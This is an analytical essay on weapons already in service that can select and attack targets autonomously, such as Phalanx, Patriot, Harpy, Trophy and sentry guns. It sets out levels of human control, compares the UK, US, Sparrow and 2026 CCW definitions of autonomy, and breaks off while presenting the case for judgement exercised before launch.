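# How Much Human Control Should Remain over Weapons That Can Already Operate Autonomously

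## Weapons in service that can select and attack targets themselves

Some weapons have an autonomous mode, in which the machine, once a person activates it, selects and attacks targets without any further human decision. Examples include the Phalanx gun on US warships, the Patriot air defence missile, a few robotic guns that guard borders and air bases, and the Israeli Harpy, a small unmanned aircraft that flies over an area and dives on radars.

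*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces automatic air defence back to the Mark 56, which Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented during the Second World War. The diplomatic debate about autonomous weapons began only in 2013, when states took up the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Many states and campaigners now ask for "meaningful human control" over attacks, meaning control that is real and not nominal, but they have not agreed on what it consists of.

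For an officer whose ship or battery already has an autonomous mode, the practical questions are when the crew may turn it on and what a person must still do while it runs. Any answer has to start with what the machine does between the first radar echo and the shot.

### One engagement, step by step

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), a Washington think tank, notes that militaries call the chain of actions that ends in an attack the "detect-to-engage" sequence, or kill chain. One example is a warship's Phalanx responding to an incoming anti-ship missile.

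The radar first detects an object by sending out radio signals and picking up the echo. The computer then tracks the object, measuring whether it is coming closer and working out whether its present path ends at the ship. Next, the computer classifies the object using very little information. Anything closing on the ship within a certain band of speeds counts as a target, and the crew can change the limits of that band by hand. A sensor pattern of this kind, here a speed and a course, is called a target profile. If several objects fit the profile, the system selects the one that threatens the ship soonest. The gun then fires. In the last step, assessment, the radar checks whether anything is still flying towards the ship.

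Diplomats call selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions", and most of the dispute is about who performs them. A commander always has to decide first whether to switch on the weapon's operating mode, where, and with what limits. After that, a person may choose the target, approve the machine's choice before the weapon fires, or watch and step in to stop the attack. The weapon can also select and attack a target with no further human involvement.

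*Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2020) sorts these possibilities into five levels, taken with small changes from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | What the machine does | What the person does | A weapon or mode of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Carries out the attack | Selects the target and starts the attack | An armed drone under remote control |
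| L2 | Proposes several targets | Chooses which to attack | Targeting software that lists candidates for a human planner |
| L3 | Selects a target | Must approve before the attack | Patriot in the mode where the operator approves each launch |
| L4 | Selects and attacks | Supervises and can veto | Phalanx in its usual mode |
| L5 | Selects and attacks within limits from the planning stage | Has no part after activation | Harpy |

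The other common set of terms comes from Human Rights Watch. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot attack without a human command, which covers L1 to L3. A person is "on the loop" at L4, where the weapon attacks by itself but a human supervises and can override it. At L5 people are "out of the loop". All these labels describe operating modes, and one weapon may have several. For example, the same Patriot battery can run at L3 in the morning and at L4 in the afternoon.

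Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, prefer to ask which tasks the machine performs and which the person keeps. They distrust scales of autonomy because different writers' levels rarely match and a scale leaves out the task itself. For example, a mine and a toaster both run without a person after activation, but only the mine raises concern.

A person in the loop can also have limited information and control. Scharre and Horowitz describe a pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot has no image of the target and relies on a computer's interpretation of the radar return, along with altitude, airspeed and identification signals. The pilot may also be unable to recall the missile after launch. Scharre and Horowitz still class the missile as semi-autonomous because the pilot has decided to attack this particular aircraft or group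 of aircraft. L2 has its own weakness, because the person chooses from a list that software has drawn up. SIPRI (2025) finds that such decision-support systems affect the human role in targeting just as autonomous weapons do.

The word "select" is also ambiguous. The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage" targets without further human intervention. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) quotes the researcher Heather Roff asking whether "select" here means "detect" or "select". If it only means detect, every homing missile qualifies, but if it means picking out a target that no person has chosen, the list shrinks to something like Harpy and the automatic modes of air defences.

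### Weapons that defend a place or a vehicle

Close-in guns are the last defence of a ship or a base. Phalanx is used mainly at sea and Germany's MANTIS on land. Both stay beside whatever they protect, watch the air around it with radar and shoot at objects seconds from impact. The radar may search for hours, but only over a small zone. Little public information exists on how crews run these guns. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that L4 is the standard setting, because the guns are used only when all other defences have failed. The crew is on the same ship or base and can physically disconnect the gun, which Scharre and Horowitz count as an important safeguard. They concede, however, that the crew may be too slow to prevent the first wrong engagement and may only be able to prevent later ones.

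Armed forces already vary which targets close-in guns may attack depending on where the guns are used. The ship-borne Phalanx can fire at fast attack boats as well as missiles. Its land version, Centurion, can engage only incoming projectiles, a difference Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute to the higher risk of hitting the wrong thing on land. Few close-in guns carry the electronic "friend or foe" equipment that larger air defences use.

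Patriot, Aegis and Iron Dome defend much bigger areas. Patriot fires from the ground and Aegis from warships, while Iron Dome protects Israeli towns from rockets. All three find aircraft, missiles or rockets by radar and classify them mainly by path and speed. Iron Dome's computer also predicts where a rocket will land and can recommend letting it fall if it threatens nothing of value. During operations, crews of such systems load the flight paths of civil and friendly aircraft and mark out zones in which it is safe to fire. Their friend-or-foe equipment sends a signal to an approaching aircraft, and a correct reply shows that the aircraft is friendly, but one that doesn't reply is not necessarily hostile.

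These systems have one mode in which the operator must approve every launch (L3) and another in which the system fires at whatever meets its parameters unless the operator aborts (L4). The automatic mode exists for speed. Britain's older Rapier system, for example, needed six seconds from detection to launch. The US Navy reserves Aegis's fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. With Patriot and Iron Dome, the choice of mode depends on the type of threat and how near it is. Boulanin and Verbruggen could not compare the rules that different armed forces follow because too little of the material is public. Publicly known fatal mistakes include the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by a US cruiser with Aegis in 1988.

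Vehicle protection systems leave a person even less time. Israel's Trophy, which the Israeli army mounts on its Merkava tanks, detects an incoming rocket or anti-tank missile and destroys or deflects it before it strikes. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a calculation from the research service of the US Congress that a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launches it from at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile launched from 10 metres. All 17 systems of this type in SIPRI's data therefore perform every step from detection to firing on their own. The tank's crew can switch the system off, but they cannot judge individual shots, so their veto at L4 amounts to deciding when the system is on. When Trophy is mounted on an unmanned vehicle, it reportedly shuts down if it loses contact with its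 operator.

The danger is to people nearby, because many of these systems use explosive charges. Trophy reportedly harmed no civilians in the 2014 Gaza war. That is mildly reassuring, but it covers only one system in one war, and Boulanin and Verbruggen add that these systems have seen too little combat to show much about their effects on bystanders.

Phalanx, Patriot and Trophy are anti-materiel weapons, meaning they target objects, while robotic sentries target people. Boulanin and Verbruggen found only three models: Samsung's SGR-A1, which South Korea had already retired by 2017, the Super aEgis II from the South Korean firm DODAAM, and Israel's Sentry Tech. All three are gun turrets that watch a perimeter day and night with ordinary and infrared cameras. They recognise people by heat and movement but cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. The SGR-A1 reportedly recognises raised arms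 as surrender, and the Super aEgis II reportedly senses explosives under clothing.

Much of the information about sentry weapons comes from their manufacturers, and accounts conflict. DODAAM's brochure gives the Super aEgis II a detection range of 3 kilometres by day and 2.2 by night. Scharre and Horowitz found some sources that gave a South Korean sentry an autonomous, supervised firing mode and others that required a person to authorise each shot. Boulanin and Verbruggen conclude that the SGR-A1 could only alert an operator, who then took over. Sources also disagree about where the weapons are used. Amoroso and Tamburrini write that the Super aEgis II watches the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas, while Boulanin and Verbruggen say that nobody has fielded either Korean model there, since the 1953 armistice forbids weapons in the zone. They trace exports of the Super aEgis II to air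 bases and other sites in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

DODAAM designed the Super aEgis II to carry out the whole attack sequence alone, including a spoken warning to the person targeted. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added one mode in which an operator must enter a password and then fire by hand, and another in which an operator supervises. The company kept the fully autonomous mode. DODAAM says that every current user has chosen the password mode, but this is the company's own account, and customers can change the setting.

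### Weapons that go out and search

A defensive gun waits for a threat to come to it. Other weapons leave the launcher before anyone knows exactly what they will hit.

Brimstone, a British missile that aircraft fire at armoured vehicles, can select and attack targets itself. The crew first judges whether friendly troops or civilians might be in an area, then assigns the missile to it and sets limits such as altitude and minimum flying time. The missile flies to the area, searches it with radar and attacks a vehicle that matches its stored profile. The flight is short, but the crew does not need to have seen that vehicle. Brimstone runs at L5 in this mode. Someone can instead steer it with a laser. According to published descriptions, its radar can tell armoured vehicles from buses, cars and buildings.

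Norway's Naval Strike Missile does something comparable against ships, using infrared images and a library of ship silhouettes. In a company presentation, its maker, Kongsberg, puts the probability of an accidental attack on a civilian ship close to zero. A technical review that Boulanin and Verbruggen cite found that automatic target recognition in general is reliable in good weather against a plain background, but that false detections rise sharply in worse weather or against a cluttered background. Kongsberg's claim and the review's finding may both be true, since open sea is a very plain background, but a harbour or a busy strait would be a harder test.

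Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area, searches for a target and destroys itself in the attack. It responds only to the signals of enemy radars. The crew programs a route and an area, and the weapon flies there, switches on its seeker and dives on a radar that fits its criteria. From its range of 500 kilometres and top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, Scharre and Horowitz calculate that Harpy can stay in the air for at least 2.7 hours. The HARM, an American missile that also homes on radars, flies for about four and a half minutes, so a pilot has to aim it at a radar whose position is already known. The two seekers may be equally sophisticated, but Harpy has some 36 times as long to find a target. A newer version, Harpy NG, can loiter for nine hours.

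The original Harpy has only the autonomous mode. Harpy NG and two other Israeli models, Harop and Orbiter 1K, also have a mode in which an operator watches through cameras and can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact. Operators seem to prefer that mode against armoured vehicles and other high-value targets, and to keep the autonomous one for radars. As far as public sources show, most loitering munitions have no autonomous attack mode, but those sources are weak. Bode (2023) catalogued 24 loitering munitions from around the world, relying partly on brochures and press releases from manufacturers, who have more reason to stress what a weapon can do than to explain how an army restricts it.

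Mines are the oldest weapons that attack without a human decision at the moment of attack, but most discussions of autonomy leave them out. An ordinary mine can wait for years until it senses pressure, contact, or a passing ship's noise or magnetism, and then it explodes where it lies. Scharre and Horowitz defend the exclusion by arguing that a mine is simple and stays put, so whoever laid it knows where it will explode, though not who will set it off. They make an exception for the encapsulated torpedo mine, which opens when a ship passes and releases a torpedo that hunts for the ship. When Scharre and Horowitz wrote, Russia and China had such a weapon, the PMK-2, in service.

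Drones that complete an attack on onboard guidance have also become common in the war in Ukraine. An operator flies the drone by radio and marks a target on the screen, then software steers the last stretch, so jamming the radio link no longer protects the target. The German Zaunkönig torpedo used the same principle in the Second World War, running straight for 400 metres and then steering towards the sound of a ship's propeller. Both weapons are semi-autonomous by Scharre and Horowitz's test, because a person chose the specific target.

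That classification depends on how the crew uses the drone. If the software loses the marked vehicle and locks on to a similar one, or if the crew sends the drone towards a stretch of road to attack any armoured vehicle it finds there, no person has chosen the target and the drone is operating at L5. An observer on the ground could not tell whether a person or the software had chosen the target, and the same recognition software might well be used in both cases.

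### How many there are

The figures usually cited are old. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had, or were developing, defensive systems with a supervised autonomous mode. In a 2017 SIPRI study, Boulanin and Verbruggen found automatic air defences in at least 89 countries. The counts differ mostly because the SIPRI study used a broader definition that included "semi-automatic" systems.

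SIPRI's dataset of April 2017 held 381 military systems, 154 of them with some autonomy in targeting. Of those 154, 49 could attack without the direct involvement of an operator. Another 50 used target recognition only to help a human decide, and for 31 the operator's role was unclear. The other 24 were unarmed, though one of these cases was doubtful. SIPRI left out guided missiles and torpedoes because listing them would have required a separate study. Roff's database, which Conn describes, includes missiles and lists 284 deployed systems from manufacturers in only five countries.

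No newer public count seems to cover the same range of weapons, and Bode's 24 loitering munitions are a sample. The total has very probably grown. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022) describes new producers in China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe, and weapons that operate for longer, over wider areas and with target profiles that users can change.

### What makes human control matter more

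International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of war, is much of the reason it matters at which level each of these weapons operates. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker should expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

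Target recognition software makes almost none of the legal judgments an attack requires. Boulanin and Verbruggen allow that it applies distinction "in a very crude manner", because it ignores everything outside its target profile. It cannot detect people near the target, so weighing civilian harm falls entirely to the person who switched the weapon on.

How heavy that burden is depends first on the kind of target. A missile diving on a ship at high speed is a military object whatever else is going on, and its speed and course are enough to identify it. A human shape is not enough to identify a military target, because the person may be a farmer, a medic, or a soldier trying to surrender, and no combination of heat and movement can show which. This is why a sentry gun at L4 raises far more objection than a Phalanx at L4, although the operator's formal role is the same.

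The longer a weapon operates and the wider the area it searches, the less its commander can rely on what they knew when they activated it. A Trophy intercept takes a fraction of a second, so hardly anything can change. A Harpy NG can loiter for nine hours, during which a good deal can change. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that the conditions that justified the launch may lapse if civilians move into the search area or the enemy sets out to surprise the attacker. A radar's signal is also the same whether it is on a bare hill or next to a block of flats. The wider the search area, the more possible radar sites it contains and the less anyone can have checked each one.

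The same weapon in the same mode can pose different risks in different surroundings. Scharre and Horowitz mention that the undersea environment is less cluttered and has less potential for civilian casualties. They also consider the weapon's destructive power, since a malfunctioning bomber does more damage than a malfunctioning machine gun. Risk also depends on whether operators can reach the machine and disconnect it, which is easier on ships and bases than in flight.

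Weapons also differ in how they recognise targets. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot follow explicit rules that engineers wrote. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, argued in April 2026 that their accidents can therefore at least be understood afterwards, because an investigator can follow the rules from input to output. Machine-learning systems instead derive their decision rules from examples. The group describes a model trained on overhead images of Houston that would do badly over Russia or Germany, where the land looks different. Such a model may keep giving wrong answers with high confidence, with nothing to alert the operator.

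Learned recognition could also help. Boulanin and Verbruggen thought in 2017 that it might teach a weapon to tell a tank from a school bus, which fixed templates do poorly, but its use in target recognition had not yet left the laboratory. It could therefore either increase or reduce the danger to civilians. If nobody can predict a weapon's errors, a commander has less basis for deciding whether to switch it on, which is the only human decision left at L5. Americans for Responsible Innovation regard the loss of radio contact as the strongest military argument for autonomy, since a weapon that depends on its operator is useless once the enemy jams the link. However, jamming also prevents anyone from calling an autonomous weapon back.

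## What the demanding and the liberal definitions of autonomy cover

Whether a Phalanx or a Harpy counts as an autonomous weapon depends on the meaning of "autonomous", which governments define very differently. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, place the British Ministry of Defence and the US Department of Defense at opposite ends of the debate. No weapon in service meets the British definition, but many meet the American one, including Phalanx, in service since 1980.

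### The demanding definition

The British ministry's doctrine on unmanned aircraft defines an autonomous system as one that is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and can then act to bring about the result its commander wants. If a commander ordered such a machine to keep enemy supplies out of a valley, it would have to grasp the purpose of the order and work out for itself that a bridge matters more than a parked truck. Amoroso and Tamburrini judge that no existing or foreseeable weapon understands goals in this way, and that nobody can make an educated guess about when one might.

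The ministry calls existing weapons that do some tasks without human control "automated" or "automatic". An automated weapon responds to its sensors by following rules that programmers fixed in advance, so anyone who knows the rules can supposedly foresee what it will do. An autonomous system's overall activity would be predictable, but its individual actions might not be. Phalanx and Harpy are automated in this sense.

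There is a good case for distinguishing the two words. Much of the worry about autonomous weapons is that a machine will replace a soldier's judgement, and Phalanx replaces very little of it because engineers and crew have decided beforehand what counts as a threat. Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reports a widespread working assumption that autonomous weapons use a target profile that their operators define, rather than defining their own sets of targets. If people always choose the category of target, the weapon arguably only carries out their choice.

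The narrow definition also keeps guns that have defended ships for decades out of a discussion of new technology. China made a similar argument at the Geneva talks on 31 August 2026. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made and unofficial transcript of the debate, China's delegate wanted "emerging technologies" to exclude long-standing weapons that international law already regulates.

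Amoroso and Tamburrini point out, however, that the British distinction does not fit machine learning. A drone that recognizes objects through machine learning does not follow rules that programmers fixed in advance, so it is not "automated" in the ministry's sense. It doesn't understand a commander's intent either, so it is not "autonomous", and the doctrine has no category for it.

The claim about predictability is also weak. Harpy follows a simple rule, but someone who knows that rule still cannot predict which radar it will hit, because that depends on which enemy crews switch on their radars while it is overhead. Amoroso and Tamburrini make the general point that a weapon's surroundings affect what it does, and that fighting in a city can make predictions based only on its rules wrong.

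The demanding definition is also convenient for governments. If no weapon meets it, a government gives up nothing by promising never to field autonomous weapons, and any legal debate about them is premature. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence criticised the ministry's definition as "out of step" with the broader understanding that other countries generally shared.

In a later statement, made in Geneva on 31 August 2026, the UK did not use understanding or intent as a test of autonomy. The delegate said that the human, not the system, exercises judgement and legal agency, and that states put controls on their systems so that they respect the law. A few days later the UK joined the consensus on a text that also contains no test of whether a machine understands anything.

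China has at times used an even more demanding definition. Its 2018 working paper listed five features of lethal autonomous weapons: a lethal payload, no human intervention or control during the whole task, no way to stop the weapon once it has started, indiscriminate effects, and an ability to learn that takes the weapon beyond what people expect. Harpy does not learn and attacks only radars, so it would fall outside this definition. A ban on weapons that meet it would probably remove few weapons from any arsenal, because few armies would want a weapon they cannot stop and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate ones.

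### The liberal definition

The current US definition is in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. Under it, a weapon system is autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The older wording had "a human operator", but the directive defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same. A system can meet this definition whether or not it understands, learns or behaves predictably.

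Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. This matches Scharre and Horowitz's test, so the same drone can count as semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how its crew uses it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, uses almost the same definition. Sari quotes its 2026 wording, which covers weapons that "select and engage" one or more targets without human intervention. Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the campaign for a ban, has used nearly identical words.

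A liberal definition admits more weapons to the category, but it does not permit anyone to build or use them. Pakistan's delegate said in Geneva in August 2026 that a characterization "does not by itself prohibit anything, permit anything or impose any obligation". A treaty limiting autonomous weapons would cover Harpy if it used the American definition, but not if it used the British one. Campaigners therefore favour a broad category. Stop Killer Robots wants states to discuss a wide range of systems and then set prohibitions and obligations within that range.

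Amoroso and Tamburrini find both definitions unsatisfactory. The British definition leaves out every weapon in service and so hides the legal and ethical problems that some of them already raise. The American one groups Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS gun, whose autonomy nobody has challenged in international talks, with Harpy NG and any future offensive machine. They think even landmines arguably qualify. They still prefer the American definition because it focuses on selecting and attacking targets, the functions that cause concern, but they treat it as a necessary but not sufficient condition.

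Their complaint about breadth would be serious if one rule had to apply to the whole category, but a treaty can include Iron Dome and Harpy and set different limits for each. Norway's delegate made a similar argument in Geneva, saying it would do no harm to include close-in guns because they raise no particular concerns about human control. He added that states would find it easier to narrow a broad category later than to widen a narrow one.

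A broad definition makes diplomatic agreement harder, though. A government whose air defences are covered may fear that limits will follow, and in talks that work by consensus, one such government can delay everyone else.

### Sparrow's middle definition

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, quoted by Amoroso and Tamburrini, has proposed a definition between the demanding and the liberal ones. He defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify possible targets and choose which to attack without human oversight. It must also be complex enough that, "even when it is functioning perfectly", some uncertainty remains about which objects or persons it will attack and why.

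This definition separates some of the weapons in service quite well. There is almost no doubt about the target of a working Trophy, and only a little more about that of Phalanx. A drone that searches for vehicles using learned recognition fits the definition best, because even its developers may be unable to say why it attacked one vehicle and ignored another.

Harpy is harder to classify. Its crew cannot know which radar it will hit, but they know exactly why it will hit one, and the machine is fairly simple. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that Sparrow does not explain which kind of complexity he means or how to measure it. They also cite Harpy NG as a relatively simple weapon that can raise serious concerns. If Sparrow dropped the requirement of complexity, Harpy would clearly qualify as autonomous, but so might an ordinary landmine.

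Uncertainty also depends on how the crew uses the weapon. The crew can be fairly sure what a Harpy will attack if it searches a small patch of desert with one known radar, but much less sure if it searches a long stretch of populated coast. Sparrow's test is therefore better for classifying missions than weapons. This makes it awkward to use in a treaty, which has to specify the weapons it covers, but a commander about to launch a weapon may find the test more useful than either government definition.

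### What states agreed in Geneva

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), in which the 128 parties to the CCW discuss autonomous weapons, adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes what counts as an autonomous weapon. Diplomats call this description a "working characterization", which leaves them free to change it if they negotiate a treaty.

*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari's post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, gives the opening text that was adopted. A lethal autonomous weapon system consists of one or more weapons and technological components "operating together". The system must be able to identify a target, select it and attack it with deadly results, all while no operator steps in. Delegates disputed most of this wording.

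States disagreed over whether to define these weapons by capability or by purpose. Israel and India wanted the text to cover weapons "designed to" attack in this way, and China wanted it to refer to systems designed to kill people. Norway and Switzerland objected. Norway's delegate argued that armies design most weapons to have some physical effect, not specifically to kill people, so a test of design intent would in practice cover only anti-personnel systems. He also thought intent would be very hard to prove.

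The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded the outcome on the last day. According to the unofficial, machine-generated United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, and that neither a system's purpose nor its primary function is decisive. He added that the group had considered proposals based on purpose or primary function but had not adopted them.

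The United States, India and Israel wanted the text to include the words "with lethal force", and Russia wanted it to refer to causing a person's death, since otherwise it would also cover attacks that only damage infrastructure. Norway's delegate replied that if the category depended on actual deaths, nobody could classify a weapon until after it had fired. The adopted wording refers to the capability to cause loss of life, so a weapon that can kill stays in the category even when it destroys an empty truck.

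Phalanx can fire on crewed boats, so it appears to qualify. Trophy is a less clear case. It shoots only at projectiles, but its explosive charges could kill people nearby, and it is unclear from the wording whether such deaths count.

Under one sub-paragraph, a system remains in the category if, before the attack, a person has set only a pool of potential targets or their characteristics. It falls outside the category if the personnel who plan or carry out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or a "specific group of targets".

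The ICRC and Pakistan feared that governments would interpret the word "group" too broadly. If "tanks in general" counted as a specific group, a crew could send a weapon to search for any tank over a wide area without the weapon counting as autonomous. Pakistan's delegate regarded this kind of munition as the main case the talks were about.

In den Bosch's recorded understanding rules that reading out. A specific group is one that the personnel have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A system that itself chooses what to attack within a class of targets stays in the category. The text therefore covers a weapon sent to destroy any tanks in a district, but not the same weapon sent against a column of vehicles that its crew has just found on a reconnaissance image. However, the understanding is a statement by the chair, so a government that dislikes it may later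 claim that the words allow more.

The chair's understanding concerns only who determined the targets, and Brazil raised a case that it does not cover. A person might choose one specific target for a loitering munition, which then searches for it for hours or even days while the circumstances change. Brazil's delegate thought that such a weapon would raise much the same problems as an autonomous one. He proposed that a system should fall outside the category only if people had also determined the time and circumstances of the attack. Switzerland supported the proposal, and Norway and Peru showed interest.

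In an earlier version of the text, a weapon had to either identify or select targets to fall within the definition. The adopted version requires it to identify, select and engage them. Norway's delegate called this a big concession, because each function added to the list gives a weapon another way to fall outside the definition. South Africa wanted to go further and write "positively identify". The Norwegian delegate agreed that a weapon should be able to do that, but pointed out that the change would exclude the weapons that cannot, which are more worrying.

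Sari doubts that the answer lies in how the text joins these functions, and would rather ask how the operator and the system divide the work. When an operator tells a weapon to look for a certain kind of vehicle and the weapon finds one, both have contributed to the selection. This also answers the argument, made for the British definition, that people always choose the category of target. They do, but the machine may still select the particular vehicle to destroy.

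The phrase "operating together" replaces "functionally integrated", which the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the chair's draft of December 2025, used for a combination of weapons and components. Sari explains that the earlier wording left out equipment that a weapon can do without, such as a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. In den Bosch said that the new phrase means much the same. Sari doubts this, because in a modern network a sensor or analysis software may supply different weapons at different times. Such equipment might now count as part of an autonomous weapon because it can contribute to an attack, and states might then have to review its legality as they do for weapons.

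SIPRI noted that an earlier draft would not cover AI decision-support systems, which suggest targets to human planners. If Sari is right, that exclusion is less certain when the software's output can also go straight to a weapon.

Norway's delegate understood that some governments wanted to keep existing close-in guns and certain fire-and-forget missiles out of the category. The definition's opening sentence does not exempt weapons for being old or defensive. A fire-and-forget missile falls outside the category when its crew has chosen the specific target. The crew of a Phalanx in its usual mode does not choose which incoming missile to shoot at, so the gun seems to fall within the category.

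Governments put off settling the argument. The text has a clause making it without prejudice to future understandings, and Türkiye's delegate relied on that clause on the last day when she called the paragraph merely descriptive. The December 2025 draft mentioned only the possible exclusion of certain types of systems, but by August delegates were also discussing a clause on inclusion. The dispute will probably return, since states agreed in November 2026 to start developing a pact, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

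### Which weapons each definition covers

The table applies the four definitions to the main kinds of weapon in service. The entries under Sparrow and paragraph 25 are inferences from the wording of those definitions and from how each weapon works.

| Weapon and mode | UK doctrine | US directive | Sparrow | Paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, usual mode | No | Yes | No | Yes, as it can attack crewed boats |
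| Patriot and Aegis, automatic mode | No | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, as they can attack crewed aircraft |
| Iron Dome, automatic mode | No | Yes | No | Unclear, as it targets rockets |
| Trophy | No | Yes | No | Unclear, as it targets projectiles |
| Super aEgis II, autonomous mode | No | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Brimstone, searching an area | No | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, unless the crew chose a particular formation |
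| Harpy | No | Yes | Doubtful, as the target is uncertain but the machine is simple | Yes |
| Drone that searches for vehicles with learned recognition | No, but not "automated" either | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drone that steers itself to a vehicle its operator marked | No | No | No | No |

Weapons with several modes are also hard to classify. Paragraph 25 covers systems according to what they are capable of, so a Patriot battery does not leave the category just because its crew switches to the mode in which they approve every launch. It might fall outside the category if approving a launch counts as determining the specific target. This is arguable, because the computer proposes the target and the operator accepts it.

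The US column has a "yes" for both Trophy, which destroys rockets, and the Super aEgis II, which can shoot people. Both weapons belong in the discussion, but that does not settle whether a commander may run either without a person approving each shot. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls the draft of paragraph 25 a workable definition that states must not narrow, and asks for separate provisions, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

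A weapon outside the category may also need limits. Norway's delegate thought that a system with a very long running time or a wide search area raises concerns about human control even if a person has determined its target. France's ambassador noted that international humanitarian law still applies to weapons that paragraph 25 leaves out. The crew of a drone that steers itself to a marked vehicle therefore has the same legal duties as any other attacker, although the drone is not autonomous under any of the four definitions.

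## The case for judgement before launch and national discretion

People disagree about how much human control autonomous weapons such as Phalanx and Harpy need. The most permissive view is that people need no fixed role at the moment of attack. Under this view, they control the weapon beforehand by deciding what it may attack, where, for how long and under what rules, and each state judges for itself whether a particular weapon needs more control. The United States has made a version of this view its official policy. Some people accept that control can happen before launch but still want international rules about it.

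### Weapons that almost nobody objects to

The first argument for this view starts from weapons that armed forces already use. In a 2014 post, *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, Scharre objected that some campaigners' minimum standards assumed far more human control than soldiers have over ordinary homing missiles. He argued that if many weapons that nobody complains about fail a standard, it has almost certainly missed what is new about autonomous ones. Scharre had helped shape the Pentagon's policy on the subject, so he was defending a position he had worked on.

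Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, applied the argument to a standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on military robots. The standard first required the commander to know everything relevant about the target and its surroundings, and to be able to respond to any changes since the attack was planned. Someone also had to think actively about the particular target, with enough time to deliberate, and there had to be a quick way to suspend or abort the attack.

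Horowitz and Scharre reply that commanders have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult. Only some modern weapons let a commander abort an attack in flight. Phalanx would also fail the standard, because its crew has no time to deliberate about a missile that is seconds away. Taken literally, the standard would forbid most weapons in any arsenal, including some that protect civilians from rockets.

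Air combat better illustrates how people control a weapon without meeting such a standard. Some air-to-air missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The missile flies to a point in the sky, switches on its seeker and attacks an aircraft that fits its parameters, without any data on the specific aircraft the pilot intends to hit. Scharre explains that pilots rely on tactics and procedures to ensure only the intended aircraft are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

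The American CBU-105 cluster weapon releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles, and each munition finds and attacks a vehicle by itself (Work, 2021, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*). US forces used it in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The pilot chooses the group, but not which munition hits which vehicle. Scharre adds that if a pilot dropped the weapon blindly into an area, it would be selecting its own targets. Human control therefore depends on what the pilot knows before releasing the weapon.

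Horowitz and Scharre also doubt that a human action at the moment of attack guarantees much control. They describe a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person has no idea what the shots are for. In their view, control has three requirements, none of which specifies when the person must decide: people must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful; and designers, testers and trainers must have made effective control possible.

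The fact that people already accept some autonomous weapons is a good argument against applying a single strict standard to all of them. It is a weaker argument for wide discretion, because people have accepted these weapons only in narrow uses. Scharre himself notes that armed forces use supervised autonomous defences only to protect crewed vehicles and bases against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Public tolerance of a ship's gun is therefore little evidence that people would accept a weapon that searches a city.

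Weapons that almost nobody objects to can still go wrong. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq and killed the pilots, and Horowitz and Scharre cite this as a real example of the worry that nobody will answer for a machine's mistake. Finally, a strict rule can include an exception. Americans for Responsible Innovation want the US Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, but they exempt time-critical defences, so the rule would not apply to Phalanx.

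### Setting the limits before launch

The second argument is that people can control a weapon through decisions made before launch. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, defends this view even in the hardest case, where nobody can steer or stop the weapon afterwards. He compares it to setting a thermostat. The device then runs the heating without further input, but the person who set it still controls the temperature, and is at fault if a visitor with a medical condition falls ill in a cold room.

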